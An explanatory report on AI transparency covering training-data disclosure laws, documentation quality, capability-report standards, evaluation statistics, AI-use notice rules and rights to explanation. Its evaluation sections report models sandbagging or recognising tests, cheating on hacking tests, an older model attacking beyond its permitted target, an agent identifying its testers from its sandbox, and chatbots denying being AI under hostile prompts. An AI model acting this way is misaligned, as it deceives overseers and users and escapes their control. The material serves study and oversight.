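11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft, and systems for national defence that only federal bodies can use.

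Developers can cover these categories with little detail, even though the list looks as thorough as the EU's template, because the law does not define "high-level summary" and many of the items are yes-or-no questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both covered all twelve soon after the law took effect, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, neither named any datasets. OpenAI disclosed that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright", which is true of almost any large collection of web pages. xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing in part that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

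Developers have little reason to write more. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the law names no agency to enforce it. It would most likely be enforced through California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while a frank disclosure could help a copyright owner win a much larger claim. In the EU, a provider that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

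### What data disclosure offers safety

Information about training data can show whether a test score is reliable. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a medical model answers 850 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, and its published score is 85%. If 300 of the questions were in its training data and it got 297 of those right, it answered only 553 of the 700 new questions correctly, or 79%. Real patients are more like the new questions, so a hospital that relied on the published score would overestimate the model's accuracy.

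Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum disclosure that each aim of data transparency requires. A developer can give some assurance that its model was not trained on test questions by describing how it removed them from its data. But someone who wants to check a particular question must be able to submit it and learn whether it was in the training set. As of January 2026, no policy required developers to offer this. Experiments on the model are a poor substitute, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it, and can reproduce word for word a passage that was not in its training data.

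Both the EU and the Californian summaries must show when data collection ended and whether it continues. The end date can help show whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. If a developer stopped collecting data in March 2026 and an exam board wrote a new exam that September, the questions can't have been in the training data.

Data disclosure can also reveal gaps and dangerous content. A hospital that learns almost all the training records came from adults will know to ask how well the model works for children. Developers can use both the EU form and California's ninth category to report filtering, such as the removal of texts about biological threats.

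The hospital should not treat the answer as proof that the model is or isn't biased. Shen and colleagues argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can make up for a shortage of records from children by giving those records more weight in training, and a model trained on balanced data can still treat groups differently. The hospital therefore also needs test results for each group.

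### A weak entry and a strong one

Suppose the vendor of an invented triage system knows that it performs worse with children. It could write:

> The system identifies 95% of urgent patients. It may perform worse for some groups, including younger patients. Staff should always use their own clinical judgement.

Every sentence is accurate, but a buyer can't tell how much worse the system is with children, who decided which patients were urgent, or where the test took place. A strong entry for the same limitation would be:

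> **The system rates too many urgent children as able to wait.** We tested version 2.1 on 12,000 arrivals at four city hospitals between January and June 2026. None of these hospitals supplied training data. Senior emergency doctors who could not see the system's ratings judged 2,000 of the patients to be urgent. The table shows how many of these the system rated as able to wait. The probable cause is that only 2% of our training records came from children. A nurse should rate every patient under 18 independently. We have no results for patients who need an interpreter, because the hospitals did not record who needed one.

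| Age | Urgent patients | Rated as able to wait | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 200 | 34 | 17% | 12–23% |
| 18 to 74 | 1,400 | 42 | 3% | 2–4% |
| 75 and over | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4–9% |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 4–6% |

Suppose a hospital sees 3,000 urgent patients a year, of whom 900 are children, 1,800 are adults under 75 and 300 are older. It knows from its own records that its nurses wrongly make 6% of urgent patients in each age group wait, a total of 180 patients a year.

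With only the weak entry, the hospital would expect the system to wrongly make 5% of urgent patients wait, or 150 a year. That is fewer than its nurses do, so the hospital would buy the system for all patients. But it treats a much larger share of children than the test hospitals did. At the rates in the table, the system would wrongly make 153 children, 54 adults under 75 and 18 older patients wait each year. The total of 225 is higher than the nurses' total.

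With the strong entry, the hospital can do this calculation before it buys. It would use the system for adults under 75 and leave children to the nurses. For the oldest patients the two error rates are the same, so the hospital could choose based on cost. The expected number of mistakes falls to 126. Sampling error is unlikely to change the decision about children, since even the low end of the range, 12%, is twice the nurses' rate. The hospital would still want a trial with its own patients, especially those who need an interpreter.

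### How documentation turns out in practice

Few real documents are as specific as the strong entry. Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that only 44.2% of models had a card and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Many of these models were hobby projects or experiments, so the results don't show what a company would write for a paying customer.

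*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied documents that companies wrote for customers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a standard AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale, then agreed on a final score. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

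Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score for use and limitations. Twenty-two received the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. When vendors did give results, they never used a public test dataset, so a city could not compare products.

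The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them as a chance to advertise. Vendors also worried that competitors would read any technical detail. Many couldn't have answered fully anyway, because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training data. Some buyers didn't want the detail. One public official said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

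The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which gave them a good view of how people use the FactSheets but made them less independent. They suspect that other disclosure schemes built on open-ended questions have the same weaknesses, but they did not test this. Vendors might write more in a confidential document required by law.

The evidence from Europe is mixed. Blankvoort and colleagues used 242 criteria to grade published training-data summaries for transparency and usefulness. By January 2026 they had found only five documents to grade, and none came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a family of Swiss open models, which scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Three others scored between 71% and 95% on the two measures.

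Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. For the template's question about data collected from the web, the company had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document its official summary, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

A high grade doesn't always mean that the public learned much. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 87% and 95%, but it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write good summaries, rich companies can too. That is fair about the effort required, but a company that has scraped much of the web has more to list and more to fear from lawsuits.

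Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing their model documentation but doesn't require them to publish it. A city choosing a model may therefore have only the information that the developer has made public. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores this public documentation against the requirements of the code and its documentation form. It points out that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risks from the developer to the public body that adopts the model.

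### Signs of poor documentation, and some remedies

Several warning signs recur in the FactSheets and the training-data summaries:

- **A score without a test.** One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer should ask who or what the vendor tested the system on, and what counted as a correct response.
- **Benefits in place of errors.** Asked about performance, another vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. The reports might still be wrong.
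- **Text that would fit any product.** An example is a model trained on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".
- **Answers to a different question.** Microsoft's sentence about obeying the law is one.
- **Blank fields and dead links.** A reader can't tell whether the question didn't apply, the company didn't know, or it preferred not to answer.
- **Essential facts in another document.** The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, lost marks because it referred readers to research papers for its list of public datasets.

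Writers can correct most of these faults with little effort. Blankvoort and colleagues advise them to follow the official template exactly, write "not applicable" where an item does not apply, keep old versions available, and put the necessary facts in the document itself. They also recommend that the AI Office add more structured questions to the template and host all the summaries on one website, because the existing ones took a long time to find.

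Better templates won't remove a vendor's reasons to be vague, so Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that public bodies treat a FactSheet as a starting point for questions to the vendor. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one sees in an hour, and how often they overrule the system. For important uses, the researchers recommend adding a pilot project, system testing or an independent audit.

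None of this helps if another company trained the model and the vendor doesn't know the answer. Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested standard entries for widely used models, so that vendors would not each have to describe the same model. Somebody would still have to get the facts from the developer. In Europe, a vendor can request them under the code of practice if the developer has signed it. American vendors have no such right under the state laws on frontier developers, so they need to negotiate for the information before they build on the model.

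## Reporting what a system can do and how dangerous it is

The hospital mainly worried about how often its software failed. Governments and researchers also worry about what a frontier model does well, such as finding flaws in computer networks or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Developers describe their tests of these abilities in a capability report, which is usually part of the system card.

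Most outsiders can't repeat these tests, so they have to judge the developer's conclusion from the report. Suppose a developer writes that it "tested the model extensively for biological risk and found no serious concern". A reader can't tell whether the testers asked ten questions or ten thousand, whether the model refused to answer or lacked the knowledge, or which result would have counted as a serious concern.

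### What belongs in a capability report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard to fill such gaps, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Version 1 has 28 criteria, and a grader gives full, half or no credit for each. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, though many of the criteria would also suit tests of hacking.

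The European Union has a similar document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Developers of systemic-risk models commit to sending one to the AI Office if they sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and others, 2025).

| What a reader needs | STREAM | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The feared harm | Type of attacker, route to harm, ability that would help | Each systemic risk, with its estimated probability and severity |
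| The test | Number and type of questions, an example, method of grading | Tasks and scoring, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Effort to bring out the ability | Model version, active safeguards, instructions, tools, limits on time and computing | Methods used, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards on and with the model's full ability brought out |
| Results | Average or best score, number of runs, margin of uncertainty | All results relevant to the risk |
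| Human baseline | Who took the test and under what conditions, or why nobody did | Comparison with human scores, where applicable |
| Threshold | Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them beforehand | Why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and what would change that judgement |
| Who ran the test | Who wrote and graded it | Access and resources of internal and outside testers |
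| Known flaws | Limits of the test, disagreements about the results | Uncertainties about how people will use the model, limits of the safeguards |

The feared harm comes first because it determines which test is relevant. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree is trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so a relevant test would have the model work out why an experiment failed. A test of textbook biology would be much less useful, because the group could look up those facts without AI.

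Developers should set the threshold before they run the test, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a high score isn't worrying. In another STREAM example, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test, and the developer registers that score as its threshold with an outside body. Real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has it. After such a score, the developer would need to run harder tests.

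STREAM is for public reports, but developers may leave out details that would help an attacker, provided an independent body has seen those details and vouches for them. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office with almost no redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The random samples help officials see whether a failed attempt was a refusal or a near miss, but five are too few to catch rare behaviour. If one output in 50 were alarming, five samples would include an alarming one only about 10% of the time, so officials will often need to use their right to ask for more.

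The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can have up to 15 more working days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. During that time, officials could have the developer's reasons without the test results behind them.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could run a bad test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, but the description would let an expert reader see that the test was bad.

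### What developers leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. These reports, from spring 2025, were among the most detailed at the time. Of 23 criteria, at least one developer fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No developer met the other seven. No developer gave an example question, fully described how its testers brought out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

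All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The developers had published their reports before it existed, so the grades show which facts developers leave out when nobody asks for them, not how developers respond to the standard.

Google DeepMind, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, which made the model look better.

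### Why the number of attempts matters

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a task once and succeed on the next try. Suppose testers give a model 20 attempts at a hacking task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

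An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Yet testers who make 20 attempts on the same model have a 36% chance of seeing, and therefore reporting, no successes.

| Attempts | Highest plausible success rate if all fail (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success at 5% per attempt |
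|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A model that always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the other 19 also has an average success rate of 5%, but it would solve no more tasks with 50 more attempts at each. Developers should therefore report results task by task. Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, but a novice with 50 different laboratory protocols can't tell which one is right without trying them.

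If a report omits the number of attempts, readers can badly misjudge the model. Suppose two developers test the same model on 100 tasks, and it has a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt. The first developer allows one attempt per task and reports a score of 5%. The second allows 50 attempts per task, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 92%. A reader who saw only the percentages would think the second developer's model was about 18 times as capable.

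The number of attempts allowed affects how people should read test results. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once". If the model had one attempt at each challenge, its success rate was 91%. If it had ten attempts at each and the challenges were equally hard, a success rate of about 21% per attempt would be enough to produce the same result.

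Small numbers of attempts also make comparisons unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated attack on a company. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer in 6 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but if the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

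### How a test can misjudge a model

**Testers may not try hard enough to bring out a model's full ability.** This work, called elicitation, can involve better instructions, software tools or more computing time. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47% under standard conditions and 64% with better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers. It would exceed a 60% threshold only on the second result.

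Results from real tests also depend on how the tests are run. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing AI agents could use changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. The EU code's safety margin is meant to allow for this uncertainty. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold has to consider that its testers may have missed something and that the model may improve after the assessment.

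Developers can state the basic conditions of a test briefly. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, Australian and EU testers gave models 10 attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens and access to two standard programming tools. They also stated the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

A developer can also admit that its elicitation was weak. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection says it ran its hacking tests with its own publicly available agent software, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity. Readers then know that the score is probably too low, but it would take a second run with specialised software to show by how much.

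A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions gets a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, even though an attacker may get around the refusals. Testers therefore often use a version without safeguards, but that version can be less capable, because the training that removes refusals can damage other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them, and recommend testing both versions.

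**The questions may be too old or too easy.** A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well from memory, as with the medical exam in the previous section. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The model may have memorised the old answers, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, the old test can't detect further improvement. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models take only months to master tests that the designers expected to stay challenging for years.

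An easy test format can also hide a newer model's progress from readers of a developer's report. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. Reed and colleagues found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when the test's designers required the models to identify every correct answer.

**The model may cheat** by reaching a test's goal through an unintended shortcut, which gets it credit for a skill it may not have. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Testers can catch cheating by reading the records of what the model did. Their report should state how many records they read and how they scored the runs in which the model cheated.

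### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It could deliberately do badly in a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging and the EU code's glossary lists as a form of deception. In a test of conduct, it could behave better than it would if unobserved.

Tests can contain many clues about who is running them. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated computing environment on its research platform. AISI had taken steps to hide where the agent was, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

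When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI said that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The new model may have better judgement, but OpenAI based the test on a real incident, so a reader would also want to know how closely the model's training resembled the test and whether the model recognised it. A reader would also want to know the number of cases, because zero in 20 would be much weaker evidence than zero in 300.

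Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a dated note clarifying how a test related to the model's training. The company also warned that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider its findings on whether the model recognises tests. The card has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which includes a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded.

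Counting such remarks is useful, but it misses a model that recognises a test and doesn't write so. Developers can report several things that together give a better picture:

- how often the model wrote that it might be in a test, for each evaluation, and how the testers searched for such remarks
- the results with and without those runs
- whether the results changed when testers removed clues or made the task more realistic
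- which checks for deliberate underperformance the testers used, and whether those checks work on models known to underperform.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, or 1%. In 600 of the runs, it wrote that it was probably in a test, and all 10 failures came from the other 400. The failure rate in those 400 runs is 2.5%, which is probably closer to the rate in real use. But the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. For instance, the more realistic tasks may also have been harder. To find out whether recognizing the test changed the model's behavior, the testers would have to run the same tasks again without the clues that revealed it was a test.

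### Reading the Zero Energy report

In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which covers most of the items in the table above. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The concern is that a model could break into a well-protected network by itself. The models' goal was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route to that goal.

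Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. With 95% confidence, their true success rates under these conditions were at least 78% and 76%, respectively. An unrelated technical problem cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's figure to 66%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

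Mathur also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but not how many attempts it made. Its true success rate could still be as high as 22% if it failed 12 times, or 63% if it failed three times.

**Typical and best results.** The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which was its fastest. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. A company planning its defences needs the fastest time, but estimating the cost of a hundred such attacks requires the median.

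The **human baseline and threshold** are the weakest points. A good baseline would be the time a skilled human team needs to reach the same goal. The nearest comparison is in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route through it. However, reviewing a design is different from attacking it. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

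Diario TI adds that AISI had expected no public model to complete the test in 2026. That forecast shows how surprising the result was, but a threshold would have shown which result called for action. OpenAI does have thresholds, and it had already put both models in its "critical" category for cybersecurity.

**Known flaws.** AISI disclosed that a wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine, although the models still had no passwords. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks.

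AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance might have improved the results. That is a fair description of what the models can do once inside a network like this one, but not of their ability to break in from outside, because the error let them skip that step. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

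Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a similar distinction in response. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves, but said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install security updates on systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days.

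## Telling people that AI was used and why it decided as it did

A capability report helps experts judge a model, but it's little use to someone whose bank has refused them a loan, or who can't tell whether the voice on the phone is human. These people need to know whether AI was involved and, if it helped to decide something important about them, why that decision was made. Legislators have mostly addressed the two needs separately, by requiring notice that AI is being used and by granting rights to an explanation.

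### Notice under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties.

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interact directly with an AI system | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Interactions where this is obvious |
| A system generates or alters images, audio, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing and minor changes |
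| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | – |
| Someone uses AI to make a deep fake, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four duties also have exceptions for fighting crime. Breaches carry the same maximum fine as failing to publish a proper summary of training data. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

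The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show what officials expect. People must get notice that they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a general statement that a website uses AI is not enough. The narrow exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious covers a coding tool sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot that customers might take for a person.

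One prominent notice is usually enough, because people start to ignore banners they see all the time. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions, and expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should learn that the caller is an AI and whom the table is for.

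Article 50 already requires a chatbot that asks the hospital's patients about their symptoms to disclose that it is an AI. But if a nurse types the symptoms into triage software, Article 50 doesn't require a notice, because the patient never interacts with the software. That patient has to rely on the separate duty to tell people about high-risk systems, which starts in December 2027.

### Hidden labels in California

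California's AI Transparency Act deals with the origin of images, video and audio. The legislature rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, only weeks after the original Act did. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law used to cover only producers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California, with exemptions for some video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology.

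These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content, as far as technically feasible. It identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier for the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers must also offer a free tool that lets anyone upload a file and check whether the provider's system made or altered it.

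If a provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to look for such changes.

SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label, so viewers will often learn that a video is fake only if someone suspects it and checks. Even then, a negative result from one company's tool doesn't show that the video is genuine, because another company's system may have made it. The EU rule on deep fakes protects viewers better here because the deployer has to tell them without being asked, but fraudsters will ignore both laws.

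### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

A label on a website disappears when a company connects the same model to a phone line. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues therefore propose in *Disclosure by Design* (2026) that the model itself say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. Users who enjoy role-play could keep the illusion until they want to end it. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether six models already behave this way.

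The researchers wrote 20 ways to ask a model whether it was human, such as "Are you a human?", and combined each with 35 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before a conversation starts. They ran each combination 10 times, which made 7,000 text conversations per model. For the two models that also accept speech, they asked the questions in six synthetic voices, which made 42,000 conversations. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 198 of the 200 they checked.

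When the system prompt only asked for a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, lowered the rate to under 50% for most models in text. An instruction never to break character lowered it further. When the prompt told the model never to say it was AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of text conversations. Even with an added instruction always to disclose when asked, the rate under the hostile prompts stayed below 25%.

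These figures count evasive answers as failures, so they don't show how often a model claimed to be human. Each conversation contained a single question in English, and a user who kept asking might have got a straight answer. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the test is cheap to run, and the results suggest that companies should repeat it on their own finished products, with their own system prompts. A company that sells a chatbot with a persona in the EU can't assume that the underlying model will answer the question honestly.

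Disclosure on request also can't help people who never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of criminals who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is an AI.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

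Lawyers disagreed for years about whether EU data protection law entitled people to an explanation of an individual automated decision. The EU Court of Justice settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

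The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

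Article 22 doesn't cover a decision in which a person plays a real part. The court had already narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person. This right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, excluding critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it (European Commission, *Article 86*). BEUC, the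 European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III but left other provisions on their original timetable. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until a court settles this, applicants would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well, and banks to prepare their explanations now.

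Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. This duty takes effect with the other postponed duties on high-risk systems.

An explanation can fail at any point between the developer and the person affected. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a design for recruitment software that uses another company's model to read CVs and score applicants. The software's provider must comply with the Act but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system, and a rejected applicant may get an explanation from someone who doesn't know why the system scored them as it did.

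### Shapley values

A bank that has to explain a refusal needs to find out which facts mattered. One popular technique, SHAP, adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the members, and the difference between the model's prediction for that applicant and its average prediction as the winnings.

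Suppose a model predicts that an applicant has a 0.60 risk of failing to repay a loan. Knowing nothing about the applicant, it would predict 0.20. With income alone it would predict 0.30, and with debt alone 0.35. The method adds the facts in every possible order and records how much each one raises the prediction:

| Order | Rise from income | Rise from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
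| Debt first, then income | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Average | **0.175** | **0.225** |

The two averages are the Shapley values. They always add up to the total increase, here 0.40, so the bank can tell the applicant that debt accounted for slightly more of the increase than income did.

The order matters because low income and high debt are worse together than separately. Low income alone would raise the risk by 0.10 and high debt alone by 0.15. Their combination adds another 0.15, which the method splits equally between them. The final figures don't show this split, so the applicant might conclude that paying off the debt would lower the risk by 0.225. That doesn't follow, because the model predicts a risk of 0.30 when the debt is unknown and might predict less for someone who has none.

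The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning the people the applicant is compared with. Most models can't run with a fact missing, so the software fills the gap with values from those people. If the bank compared this applicant only with people it had recently refused, whose average risk was 0.55, income and debt would together account for a rise of only 0.05. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so for many models the software only estimates each fact's contribution from a sample.

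Filling the gaps can produce data for people who don't exist, such as a pensioner with a student's work history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminated by race when given real people's data but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. The two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, often reported the harmless rule, though SHAP was harder to fool. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a company's own Shapley values as proof that its model is fair.

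### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the facts that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly so that companies could explain decisions without revealing how their models work.

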